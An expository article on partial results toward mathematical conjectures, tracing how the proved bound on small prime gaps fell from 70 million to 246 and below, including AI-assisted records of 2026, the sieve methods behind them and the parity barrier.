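# Quantitative partial results toward mathematical conjectures as a model for measuring progress

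## What is a partial result toward an all-or-nothing conjecture?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved. Many famous conjectures are all-or-nothing, meaning that each is either proved or not. Mathematicians still publish a great deal of work toward such proofs, and much of it gives quantitative partial results. A quantitative partial result is a proved statement containing a number. If that number reached a certain value, the statement would become the conjecture or come close to it. The best-known example concerns the gaps between prime numbers.

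### The twin prime conjecture as the end of a family

A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number X, the average gap between consecutive primes is about log X (the natural logarithm), or roughly 21 near a billion. Yet pairs of primes that differ by only 2 still occur, such as 11 and 13, 17 and 19, and, just past a billion, 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. It is usually dated to 1849, when the French mathematician Alphonse de Polignac conjectured more broadly that every positive even number occurs infinitely often as the gap between consecutive primes. A computer search cannot settle the twin prime conjecture, because it can find only finitely many pairs.

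Replacing the 2 with a variable B turns this single statement into a family of statements of the form "infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most B." With B = 2, this is the twin prime conjecture. With B = 246, it is a theorem proved in 2014, which Lean's *Bounded gaps between primes* states precisely: for every n, there are primes p < q with n ≤ p and q − p ≤ 246. In other words, there is always another such pair further on. Before 2013, nobody could prove the statement for any B. That year Yitang Zhang proved it for B = 70 million, and by early September 2026 the bound had been reduced to 186.

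Number theorists write H1 for the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often (Stadlmann 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes*). The twin prime conjecture is that H1 = 2, and each bounded-gap theorem has the form H1 ≤ B for some number B.

As MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* explains, H1 ≤ 246 implies that at least one of the even gaps from 2 to 246 occurs infinitely often, but not which one. The twin prime conjecture is that 2 is one of the gaps that do. A bound of 186 cuts the number of candidates from 123 to 93. A bound of 4 would cut it to two but still leave the conjecture open.

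### The vocabulary

Six terms recur in this kind of work.

- A bound is a number that some quantity provably never exceeds, or never falls below. H1 ≤ 246 is an upper bound. H1 ≥ 2 is a lower bound and a trivial one, because every gap after the one between 2 and 3 is even.
- A constant is a fixed factor in front of a growing expression. In 1929 Backlund proved that the largest gap between primes up to X is at least about 2 log X, and a year later Brauer and Zeitz raised the 2 to 4, according to the historical table in *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026).
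- An exponent is a power in a formula. The number of primes below x differs from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant times x^θ log x, and the question is how small θ can be. OpenAI proved this with θ = 7/8 in the autumn of 2026, a result whose consequences Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, works out.
- The endpoint is the value at which the conjecture itself would follow. For H1 it is 2. For θ it is 1/2, which corresponds to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how regularly the primes are distributed.
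- A conditional result is a theorem that holds if some other unproved statement holds. If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, then H1 ≤ 12.
- A barrier is a proof or strong argument that a given class of methods cannot pass a certain value. Sieves, the methods behind all the bounds on H1 above, cannot by themselves separate numbers with an odd count of prime factors from numbers with an even count, and this parity barrier keeps them from reaching H1 = 2.

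Some numbers can be improved without approaching a final value. Early lower bounds for large gaps between primes were constant multiples of log X, and raising the constant from 2 to 4 was a real improvement. But there was no final constant to reach, because in 1931 Westzynthius proved a lower bound that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log X.

### Five ways to fall short

A partial result can be a better number, a special case, a statement about almost all cases, a conditional theorem or a weakened conclusion. These kinds overlap (one could also call H1 ≤ 246 a weakened conclusion), but they differ in what remains to be proved.

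One kind of partial result improves a number in an earlier statement without changing the statement's form. Stadlmann's paper of August 2026 lowered the bound on H1 from 246 to 240. The change looks small because the method can produce only certain values, and 240 is the next one below 246.

A special case is the full conclusion for part of the range. Fermat's Last Theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any n above 2. Fermat himself proved it for n = 4, about 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it for every n. The twin prime conjecture is a special case of Polignac's broader conjecture, for a gap of 2. Special cases are common enough to be counted separately. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, it counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved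 in special cases.

A statement holds for "almost all" numbers if the share of exceptions among the numbers up to x shrinks to zero as x grows. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and in the late 1930s Chudakov, van der Corput and Estermann each proved this for almost all even numbers. Their result still allows infinitely many exceptions. There are infinitely many square numbers, for example, but only a thousand of them are in the first million positive integers, and their share keeps falling. This kind of result doesn't help with twin primes, because their share of the primes also shrinks to zero, so a theorem about almost all primes could hold whether or not there are infinitely many twins.

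A conditional theorem moves the unproved part into an assumption. MathWorld lists two such theorems for prime gaps. James Maynard proved H1 ≤ 12 assuming the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which concerns how evenly primes spread among the possible remainders on division. The Polymath8 project, an open online collaboration, proved H1 ≤ 6 assuming a stronger, generalised form of that conjecture. Although 6 is much closer to 2 than 186 is, the two bounds do not belong in one ranking, because H1 ≤ 186 is proved unconditionally, while H1 ≤ 6 so far depends on an unproved assumption.

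The value of a conditional theorem depends on whether its assumption is true. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof made all those theorems unconditional, with no further work by the people who had proved them. The released archive also covers a generalisation to the functions that govern primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'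 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), so theorems that had assumed this generalisation became unconditional too. If the hypothesis had turned out false, the theorems would still have been valid deductions, but of little use because their premise was false.

The fifth kind of partial result keeps the conjecture's setting but proves a weaker conclusion. The classic example is Chen's theorem. In 1973 the Chinese mathematician Chen Jingrun published a proof that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors. The primes 11, 13 and 23 qualify, because 13 is prime, 15 = 3 × 5 and 25 = 5 × 5. The prime 43 does not, because 45 = 3 × 3 × 5. The twin prime conjecture is the same statement with "at most one" in place of "at most two".

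Chen relaxed the twin prime conjecture by keeping the distance at exactly 2 and letting the second number have up to two prime factors, while Zhang kept both numbers prime and allowed a larger distance. In an interview by 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who obtained the bound of 186 with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes these as the two relaxed routes toward the conjecture. Both theorems have the form "either there are infinitely many twin primes, or something else happens infinitely often". In Zhang's theorem the alternative is a larger gap, such as 4, 6 or 8, and in Chen's it is a p + 2 with exactly two prime factors. Measured by the number of prime factors, the conjecture has been one step away since 1973. Measured by the size of the gap, it was 184 away in September 2026. Neither theorem establishes which scale better indicates how much work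 remains.

### What a proved bound guarantees

A proven bound is permanent. As djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". Zhang's 2013 bound of 70 million is still true, although later records have made it obsolete. Announced proofs do not have this permanence. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs in its October release and repaired fourteen others within days, which Leech and his co-authors regard as normal at the frontier.

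A bound also implies every weaker bound in its family. For example, H1 ≤ 186 implies H1 ≤ 240, H1 ≤ 246 and H1 ≤ 600, so the best bound is enough to describe what is known about H1. This holds only within a family. Chen's theorem does not imply any bound on H1, and no bound on H1 above the endpoint implies it.

Finally, other people can use a theorem without redoing its proof, or even reading it. Stadlmann reached 240 by combining the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, a 1965 result on how evenly primes spread among remainders, with newer estimates for divisors that have only small prime factors. Three days after her paper, a team at the company Axiom Math published a bound of 212 that built on her work, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out at the time. OpenAI's computer-checked argument for 186 likewise uses two established estimates from the earlier literature. By October, *Clusters of primes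 revisited* (2026) had addressed the related problem of short intervals that contain several primes, and it cited the summer's papers.

### Is a smaller number a nearer proof?

None of these guarantees measures how close the conjecture is to being proved, and number theorists have expressed different views on that. When Zhang's result came out, Dan Goldston, whose work had prepared the ground for it, joked that 70 million was only a factor of 35 million from the target of 2, and added, "Every step down is a step towards the ultimate answer." A Nature report carried the remark, and the forum thread *Proof involving pairs of prime numbers* preserves it. This is plainly right as a description of the scale, since the bound must fall below 186 to reach 2.

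It is less clear whether each step down makes the next one more likely. In a comment printed at the front of Broughan's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Andrew Granville judged that the existing techniques, pushed to their limit, would give 12 or arguably 6, so a feasible plan for proving the conjecture still needed new ideas. Su holds a similar view of his own record. He told 韩 that shrinking the constant and proving the conjecture involve different difficulties, and that the difficulty of a step is not proportional to its size. He said the step from 246 to 188 went fairly smoothly, while the last step, from 188 to 186, took the most work. In his view, Zhang's theorem mattered because it changed what mathematicians thought they could prove, and the figure of 70 million had little to do with its importance.

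The Riemann hypothesis is, at least on its face, a contrary example. Until the autumn of 2026 nobody had proved the estimate above with any θ below 1. OpenAI announced θ = 7/8 on 6 October. The next day, in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) mentioned how crucial a step this was toward the full hypothesis as one of the things he might have discussed. The full proof appeared just over six weeks after the announcement. The order of events does not by itself show that the earlier result helped, but anyone who had taken 7/8 as a sign that 1/2 was close would have been right.

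When is a better number evidence that a proof of the conjecture is nearer, in the sense that someone who learns of it should think a proof more likely, or likely to come sooner? People who measure progress in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have reason to ask a similar question, because some of their scores report what fraction of the gap between a baseline and a target a method has closed. They may ultimately want something closer to a yes or no answer about whether a system is safe to rely on, and a rising fraction helps them only as far as it bears on that answer.

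## How did the bound on prime gaps fall from infinity to 246?

Every proof so far that H1 is finite follows a plan that Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım worked out in 2005. The plan is to take several numbers at fixed distances from one another and try to show, by averaging, that at least two of them are prime infinitely often. The proofs behind the bounds of 70 million, 4,680, 600 and 246 differ in how they average and in which results they use about how primes spread among remainders.

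### Averaging over translates

The argument starts from a tuple, a fixed list of k whole-number shifts. Adding a whole number n to each shift in the tuple {0, 2, 6} gives n, n + 2 and n + 6, which together form a translate of the tuple. If infinitely many translates contain at least two primes, then infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 6 apart, so H1 ≤ 6. For any other tuple, the same reasoning bounds H1 by the tuple's width, its largest shift minus its smallest.

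The tuple has to be admissible, meaning that for every prime p, its shifts miss at least one remainder modulo p. The tuple {0, 2, 4} is not admissible, because its shifts leave the remainders 0, 2 and 1 modulo 3. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, so all three are prime only for 3, 5, 7. The tuple {0, 2, 6} is admissible because its shifts are all even, leave only the remainders 0 and 2 modulo 3, and are too few to cover all the remainders modulo 5 or any larger prime. No admissible triple is narrower, because the shifts must all be even or all odd, and {0, 2, 4} is the only narrower pattern of that kind.

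For n from 100 to 199, the hundred translates of {0, 2, 6} contain 60 primes in total, counting a prime each time it appears. That is an average of 0.6 per translate, which is too low to guarantee that any translate contains two primes. If we keep only those n for which none of n, n + 2 and n + 6 is a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, eight values remain: 101, 107, 131, 137, 161, 167, 191 and 197. Their translates contain 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 2 primes, an average of about 2.4. Whenever the average is above 1, some translate must contain at least two primes, since the number of primes in a translate is a whole number. We can check eight translates directly, but averaging is useful when n is so large that nobody can list the primes and the average can still be estimated.

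The general version gives every n between N and 2N a weight w(n) that is never negative. It then compares two sums:

- the total weight, which is the sum of w(n);
- the weighted prime count, which is the sum of w(n) times the number of primes among n + h₁, …, n + hₖ.

If the weighted prime count exceeds the total weight for every large N, then infinitely many translates contain two primes. In the example, the weight was 1 for eight values of n and 0 for the other 92.

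Those weights stop working for large N. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/log N. Avoiding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 8 numbers in every 30, which raises the probability to about 3.75/log N. The average number of primes in a translate is then about 11.25/log N, which falls below 1 once N passes roughly 77,000. To keep the average above 1, the sieve has to account for more primes as N grows, up to some power of N.

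Number theorists do this with weights of a form that Atle Selberg introduced. They take all the divisors d of the product (n + h₁)(n + h₂)…(n + hₖ) up to a cutoff R, attach a coefficient λ(d) to each, add the coefficients up and square the result:

w(n) = ( Σ λ(d) )², over divisors d ≤ R.

A square is never negative, so they can choose the coefficients freely, and a good choice puts most of the weight on those n whose translates have few prime factors. A larger R makes the sieve sharper but the prime count harder, because multiplying out the square pairs every divisor with every other one. Each pair imposes a condition on n modulo a number that can be as large as R². Computing the total weight only requires counting the whole numbers that satisfy this condition, which is easy as long as R² stays below N, but computing the weighted prime count requires counting the primes that satisfy it.

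### Level of distribution

Every prime except 2 and 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending accounts for a quarter of the primes. More generally, when primes are divided by any fixed number q, their remainders are spread evenly in the long run among those that have no factor in common with q. The sieve requires this even spread for divisors that grow along with the primes, but only on average over the divisors.

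Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, π(x; q, a) the number of those that leave remainder a on division by q, and φ(q) the number of remainders that share no prime factor with q. For each q, take the largest error |π(x; q, a) − π(x)/φ(q)| over those remainders. Maynard (2013) says in *Small gaps between primes* that the primes have level of distribution θ if, for every fixed A, the sum of these errors over all q ≤ x^θ is at most a constant times x/(log x)^A.

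The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 establishes this for every θ below 1/2. For primes up to a trillion, that means divisors up to nearly a million. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would extend it to every θ below 1. The paired divisors reach R², so the sieve can use R up to about N^(θ/2), or about N^(1/4) with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis does not help here. It bounds the error for each divisor separately, but over essentially the same range of divisors as Bombieri–Vinogradov.

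### Why 1/2 was just short

Before 2005, number theorists measured small gaps against the average gap, log p. They looked for the smallest number c such that, for every d greater than c, infinitely many gaps are smaller than d log p. In 1926 Hardy and Littlewood proved that c is at most 2/3, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1940 Erdős proved, without any unproved assumption, that c is below 1. Bombieri and Davenport lowered the upper bound to 0.4665 in 1965, and Maier had lowered it to 0.2484 by 1988. Goldston, Pintz and Yildirim recount this history in *Primes in Tuples I* and prove that c = 0.

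Zero is the best possible value of c, but the result did not show that H1 is finite. If the smallest gaps near p grew like the square root of log p, for example, c would be 0 and H1 would be infinite. So one sequence of constants had improved as far as it could without giving any finite bound on H1.

The new weights that gave c = 0 also came very close to a finite bound. Selberg's standard coefficients favour those n for which all k members of the translate are nearly prime at once. With them, the average number of primes comes out at about θ × k/(k + 1), which is below 1 even if θ is 1. But the argument needs only two primes among the k numbers. Goldston and colleagues therefore designed their coefficients to detect translates whose members have at most k + l prime factors between them, where l is an extra allowance. The average becomes approximately

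θ × k/(k + 2l + 1) × (2l + 1)/(l + 1).

With seven shifts and l = 1, this is 1.05 × θ, which exceeds 1 when θ is above 20/21. The narrowest admissible tuple with seven shifts has width 20, so the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture would give H1 ≤ 20. Combining several such weights reduced the number of shifts to six and this conditional bound to 16.

The middle factor is always below 1 and the last factor always below 2, so the average is always below 2θ, though it can come arbitrarily close. With 421 shifts and l = 10, a level of 0.55 gives an average of 1.0001, just enough for a finite bound. The proved level of 1/2 gives 0.909, and adding shifts brings the average closer to 1 without reaching it. Any level above 1/2 would give some finite bound, but the values computed in *Primes in Tuples I* show that the number of shifts needed rises steeply as the level approaches 1/2.

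| Level of distribution assumed | Shifts needed | Resulting bound on H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 42 |
| 0.70 | 22 | 90 |
| 0.60 | 65 | 336 |
| 0.55 | 193 | 1,204 |

The paper describes its theorem as "within a hair's breadth" of bounded gaps. Maynard's survey *Gaps between primes* (2019) explains that the sieve fails when the cutoff R is just below the fourth root of N and would succeed if R were just above it. Soundararajan proved that better weights of the same kind could not make up the difference, since at level 1/2 no smooth choice of coefficients depending only on the size of d brings the average above 1.

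So in 2005 the remaining ways forward were to prove something stronger than Bombieri–Vinogradov or to find a different kind of weights. Goldston and his co-authors listed both as open questions, and warned that any improvement of the level beyond 1/2 "probably lies very deep".

### Zhang's theorem

In the 1980s Bombieri, Fouvry, Friedlander and Iwaniec had already gone past 1/2 in a restricted sense, proving estimates with exponents as large as 1/2 + 1/14, or about 0.571. These estimates did not give bounded gaps, because they apply to one fixed remainder, such as 1, as the divisor d varies. The sieve uses the remainders that make the product (n + h₁)…(n + hₖ) a multiple of d, and these change with d.

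According to Goldston's *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Yitang Zhang submitted his proof in late April 2013. His exponent was much smaller, 1/2 + 1/584, or about 0.5017, but it applies to the remainders that the sieve needs. It covers only divisors whose prime factors are all small. Zhang's paper, which has the same title as Stadlmann's, gives two reasons why this is enough. Divisors with a large prime factor contribute relatively little to the two sums, so the sieve still works without them. The errors from the remaining divisors are easier to estimate because one can split each divisor into two factors of nearly any chosen sizes.

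The number 30,030 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 shows how the splitting works. To find a divisor close to 1,000 but no larger, one can multiply the prime factors one at a time, which gives 2, 6, 30, 210 and then 2,310, and stop at 210. Since no prime factor is above 13, this procedure always ends within a factor of 13 of the target. The prime 30,029, by contrast, has no divisor near 1,000, because its only divisors are 1 and itself.

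Zhang uses this freedom to write each divisor as d = r × q, with r matched to the length of one of the sums inside the error term. He then rearranges the error into sums of oscillating terms. Others had already used theorems of André Weil and Pierre Deligne to bound how much the terms in these sums cancel. Because the sieve's divisors go only slightly past the square root of x, he only has to improve on the trivial estimate by a small power of x. Motohashi and Pintz had noticed earlier that divisors with small prime factors might suffice (Polymath 2014, *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type*), but Zhang was the first to prove the estimate.

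Zhang's exponent is so close to 1/2 that he needed a very large tuple. He proved that every admissible tuple with at least 3.5 million shifts has infinitely many translates containing two primes. For the shifts, he took 3.5 million primes, all larger than 3.5 million. This tuple is admissible because the shifts miss at least one remainder modulo every prime. They miss 0 modulo any prime below 3.5 million, since none of them is a multiple of it, and modulo any larger prime there are more remainders than shifts. There are more than 3.5 million primes between 3.5 million and 70 million, so the tuple's width is below 70 million.

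Zhang proved a new theorem about primes that gave the first finite bound. He arrived at 70 million through rounding and convenience. He called the condition on the number of shifts crude and left the search for a smaller bound to others.

### Polymath8a: from 70 million to 4,680

Others took it up within days. Terence Tao soon organised the effort as the Polymath8 project, whose first phase has the name Polymath8a. Three quantities fed into the bound, and participants could work on each separately. One was the exponent in Zhang's estimate. It determined how many shifts the sieve needed, and the number of shifts determined how narrow a tuple could be. The Polymath8 project's record table gives dates and reasons for the improvements, including these:

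| Date in 2013 | Shifts k | Bound on H1 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's theorem |
| 30 May | 3,500,000 | 57,554,086 | narrower tuples of the same size |
| 2 June | 866,605 | 13,008,612 | a tighter estimate of one term in Zhang's sieve |
| 3 June | 341,640 | 4,802,222 | a less wasteful way to get from the exponent to k |
| mid-June | 6,329 | 60,740 | better weights and stronger estimates for primes |
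| 23 June | 1,466 | 12,006 | a truncated sieve due to Pintz, and further estimates |
| 27 July | 632 | 4,680 | further estimates |

Participants lowered the bound from 70 million to 4.8 million almost entirely by tuning Zhang's argument. They kept essentially his own estimate about primes and tightened the rest.

After that, much of the progress came from new estimates. The finished paper raises the exponent from 1/2 + 1/584 to 1/2 + 7/300, or about 0.523. Some of the increase came from exploiting the factorisation of divisors more thoroughly, and some from using Deligne's results in a stronger form. These are new theorems, although the general strategy is Zhang's. The group also developed a version of the argument that avoids Deligne's results, which by August gave 1,783 shifts and a bound of 14,950.

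The narrowest admissible tuple with k shifts has width somewhere near k log k, and finding narrow ones means choosing which remainder to remove modulo each prime. On 5 June alone, several people used computer searches to lower one provisional bound by about 2%, from 397,110 to 387,974, without changing the number of shifts. Reducing the number of shifts mattered far more, because the width shrinks a little faster than k.

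### Maynard and Tao: weights in many variables

In October 2013 James Maynard announced a different approach at a meeting in Oberwolfach. Tao found a similar one independently at about the same time. Neither approach needed Zhang's theorem. Both kept the level of distribution at 1/2 and changed the sieve weights, which was the other way to improve on the 2005 work.

Each divisor d of the product (n + h₁)…(n + hₖ) is a product d₁d₂…dₖ, in which d₁ divides n + h₁, d₂ divides n + h₂, and so on. (Very small primes can divide more than one member, but the proof handles them separately.) The weights of Goldston and his co-authors depend only on the size of d, whereas Maynard's coefficients depend on d₁, …, dₖ individually. The sieve can then give one large divisor of a single member a different weight from many small divisors spread over all of them, even when the two products are equally large.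 Kedlaya's lecture notes *Bounded gaps between primes: outline* describe the older weights as the special case in which the coefficients depend only on the product.

Selberg had suggested weights of this kind for the twin prime problem, and Goldston and Yıldırım had tried a version in which every dᵢ had to be below R^(1/k). Maynard requires only that the product d₁d₂…dₖ be below R, which allows many more combinations of the dᵢ.

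The choice of weights then turns into a problem in calculus. Write tᵢ = log dᵢ / log R, so that each tᵢ is at least 0 and they add up to at most 1. A function F(t₁, …, tₖ) on this region determines the coefficients. Two kinds of integral describe the outcome:

- I(F) is the integral of F² over the region, and is proportional to the total weight.
- Jᵢ(F) measures how often n + hᵢ is prime. One integrates F over tᵢ alone, squares the result, and integrates that over the remaining variables.

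The average number of primes in a translate is (θ/2) × (J₁ + … + Jₖ)/I. Maynard defines Mₖ as the largest value that the ratio (J₁ + … + Jₖ)/I can approach over all permitted functions F. This gives his criterion that if Mₖ > 2/θ, every admissible tuple with k shifts has infinitely many translates with at least two primes. The condition is Mₖ > 4 with the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, where θ is just under 1/2, and Mₖ > 2 under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

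For the tuple {0, 2, 6}, the simplest function, F = 1, can be worked out by hand. The region is a tetrahedron of volume 1/6, so I = 1/6. Integrating 1 over t₁ gives 1 − t₂ − t₃, and integrating the square of this over the triangle where t₂ + t₃ ≤ 1 gives J₁ = 1/12. By symmetry J₂ and J₃ have the same value, so their sum is 1/4 and its ratio to I is 3/2. That is well short of 4, and the average at level 1/2 is only 3/8.

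No choice of F makes {0, 2, 6} satisfy Maynard's criterion, even under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014) proves that Mₖ is at most k/(k − 1) × log k, which is about 1.65 for k = 3. The conditional bound of 6 therefore required a stronger assumption and a modified criterion.

Maynard proved that M₅ > 2, which gives his conditional bound of 12 with the tuple {0, 2, 6, 8, 12}. He also proved that M₁₀₅ > 4, which gives H1 ≤ 600 with an admissible tuple of 105 shifts and width 600 that Thomas Engelsma had computed.

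The older weights correspond to functions F that depend only on the sum t₁ + … + tₖ, and for these the ratio can never exceed 4. This is the same obstacle as before, since a ratio of 4 at level 1/2 gives an average of exactly 1. Maynard showed that for general functions Mₖ grows without limit, roughly like log k, so the level no longer has to exceed 1/2. *Levels of Distribution and the Affine Sieve* (2014) points out that any positive level is enough for Maynard's method, so even the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem is more than it needs. At a level of 0.1 the criterion would be Mₖ > 20, which requires at least 485 million shifts, but the bound would still be finite.

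Maynard also used the new weights to prove that for every m there is a fixed length such that infinitely many intervals of that length contain m + 1 primes. The earlier method could not produce three primes in a bounded interval, even assuming the full Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

Maynard stresses in his paper that his proof of the bound of 600 uses none of Zhang's technology. It relies on a 1965 theorem and an essentially elementary sieve argument. Had he found it a year earlier, the bound would have fallen from infinity to 600 in a single step. The size of each reduction doesn't show how powerful the method was. Polymath8a had reduced the bound by a factor of about 15,000, while Maynard reduced it from 4,680 to 600, a factor of about 8. But Maynard's method was more powerful, and it made part of Polymath8a's draft essentially obsolete.

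The estimates for primes in that draft remained valuable as theorems, and the best bounds for intervals containing three or more primes still rely on estimates of this type.

Calculation also contributed to Maynard's advance. The record table lists 700 shifts for his announcement on 23 October, 110 shifts with a bound of 628 a day later, and 105 shifts on 19 November. The new weights made a small tuple possible, and the choice of F determined how small it could be.

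### Polymath8b: from 600 to 246

In the project's second phase, Polymath8b, Tao and the Polymath participants worked on Maynard's method. Much of their work went into estimating Mₖ more accurately. They took F to be a combination of many polynomials, computed the integrals for each pair, and put the results into a matrix. The largest ratio that this family can give is then an eigenvalue of the matrix problem, which a computer can find. Every such F gives a lower bound on Mₖ, and a larger family usually gives a better one.

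These calculations gave M₅₄ > 4.00238, just above the required 4. The narrowest admissible tuple with 54 shifts has width 270, so a better choice of F lowered the bound from 600 to 270 without changing Maynard's criterion. This version of the criterion cannot work with 50 shifts, because the upper bound on Mₖ gives M₅₀ < 3.992.

To get further, Polymath changed the criterion. Calculating the total weight requires only counting whole numbers, and at level 1/2 this can be done with a much larger cutoff than counting primes allows. Polymath used some of that room by letting the variables tᵢ add up to as much as 1 + ε instead of 1. In the prime count, this creates pairs of divisors whose product is too large for the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem. But the prime count is a sum of squares, so dropping a non-negative part of it still leaves a valid lower bound. In the remaining part, a divisor as large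 as R^(1+ε) is paired only with divisors of at most R^(1−ε), so their product is at most R².

The drawback is that the integrals Jᵢ now cover a smaller region, but for a small ε the gain outweighs the loss. With ε = 1/25 and 50 shifts, the modified ratio exceeds 4.0043. The narrowest admissible tuple of 50 shifts has width 246, which is the bound the group published in 2014. This last step, from 270 to 246, needed a modest new idea and heavy computation. Stadlmann notes that the polynomials had degree up to 27.

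Polymath8b did not use the stronger estimates from Polymath8a for this bound either. They would have allowed a larger cutoff, but only for divisors with small prime factors, and that restriction shrinks the region where F can be nonzero. The larger cutoff outweighed this loss for three or more primes in an interval, but not for two. In 2026, Stadlmann became the first to combine the two lines of work, on the distribution of primes and on the weights, to bound H1.

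## Why can the same method not reach 2, and what did the records of 2026 change?

Maynard's criterion requires the ratio Mₖ to exceed 4 at the proved level of distribution, or 2 under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture. Polymath had also shown that Mₖ is at most k/(k − 1) × log k, so number theorists could work out in 2014 a limit on what the criterion could give.

### The limit of Maynard's criterion

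*A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote with the mathematician Romyar Sharifi prompting it, gives a proof of the upper bound on Mₖ that takes only a few lines. The proof bounds Jᵢ by fixing every variable except tᵢ, writing s for the sum of the fixed ones, and giving each value of tᵢ the positive weight 1 − s + (k − 1)tᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the integral of F over tᵢ is at most the integral of 1/weight times the integral of weight × F². The integral of 1/weight from 0 to 1 − s equals (log k)/(k − 1) for every s. For any choice of t₁, …, tₖ, the k weights add up to k, so J₁ + … + Jₖ is at most (k log k)/(k − 1) times I for every F.

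At level of distribution θ, the criterion requires Mₖ > 2/θ. The table gives the smallest number of shifts for which the inequality does not rule this out, and the width of the narrowest admissible tuple of that size.

| Level of distribution | Ratio needed | Fewest shifts not ruled out | Narrowest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 51 | 252 |
| 0.525 | 3.81 | 42 | 196 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | 25 | 110 |
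| 0.75 | 2.67 | 12 | 42 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

At level 0.5 the criterion cannot give a bound below 252. In practice it has worked with 54 shifts, which give a bound of 270. For 53 shifts, the largest ratio that Paweł Lewulis found in *Clusters of primes revisited* is 3.990. For 50 shifts he found 3.937, and the limit is 3.992, so a better choice of F could raise that ratio by at most 1.4%.

*On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (Stadlmann, 2023) proves the exponent 0.525, or 1/2 + 1/40, only for divisors whose prime factors are all small, so the second row describes what would follow if the exponent held for every divisor.

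The last row is Maynard's conditional bound of 12. By the inequality, M₄ is at most 1.85 for four shifts and M₅ is at most 2.01 for five. Maynard proved that M₅ > 2, so five shifts are enough, but only by a small margin. Even with the level of distribution raised to that of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, this criterion cannot give a bound below 12.

### Two ways around that limit

Polymath reached 50 shifts anyway, because its enlarged sieve lets the variables add up to 1 + ε instead of 1. If they can add up to S, the same proof gives an upper limit of S × k/(k − 1) × log k. With S = 1.04 and 50 shifts, this is about 4.15, which is above the ratio of 4.0043 that Polymath found. The limit of 252 applies only to the criterion with a sum of 1, and Polymath's slightly different criterion has a lower limit.

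Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture there is no such room, because the cutoff R is already close to the square root of N. Beyond that, even the total weight, which only involves counting whole numbers, becomes hard to compute. The generalised conjecture predicts that many sequences built from products, as well as the primes, are spread evenly among remainders. These sequences include the divisor sums that the sieve attaches to each member of a translate. Polymath could therefore treat the sum attached to one member as the sequence, and count only the divisors of the other members against the cutoff.

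This lets the variables add up to as much as 3/2 for three shifts, with some extra conditions on F. The upper limit rises from 1.65 to 2.47, and Polymath found a function that gives more than 2. Every admissible triple then has infinitely many translates with at least two primes. The narrowest, {0, 2, 6}, has width 6, so H1 ≤ 6.

These two conditional results are the source of the 12 and the 6 in Granville's judgement of the existing techniques.

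### The parity barrier

Even the strongest of these conjectures about remainders does not let a sieve lower the bound from 6 to 4 or 2. Atle Selberg had found the reason by about 1950, and it applies to sieves in general.

A sieve starts from counts of how many numbers in a set are multiples of d, for each d up to some limit. Every whole number has either an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). Of the numbers up to a million, 500,265 have an odd number of prime factors and 499,735 have an even number. The split is 50,144 odd to 49,856 even among the multiples of 10, and 507 to 493 among the multiples of 1,000. The prime number theorem implies that, for any fixed d, the odd and even shares of the multiples of d both approach one half as the range grows.

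So the information available to a sieve is practically the same for both sets. But all 78,498 primes up to a million are in the odd set. If a sieve could derive a positive lower bound on the number of primes from this information alone, the same argument would give that bound for the even set, which contains no primes. The best lower bound it can give is therefore zero.

Chen's theorem avoids the difficulty by allowing p + 2 to have either one or two prime factors, so the number of factors can be odd or even. The bounds on H1 avoid it by using more than two numbers. Two numbers can always have numbers of prime factors with opposite parity, in which case they are not both prime, but among three numbers at least two must have the same parity. The narrowest admissible triple has width 6.

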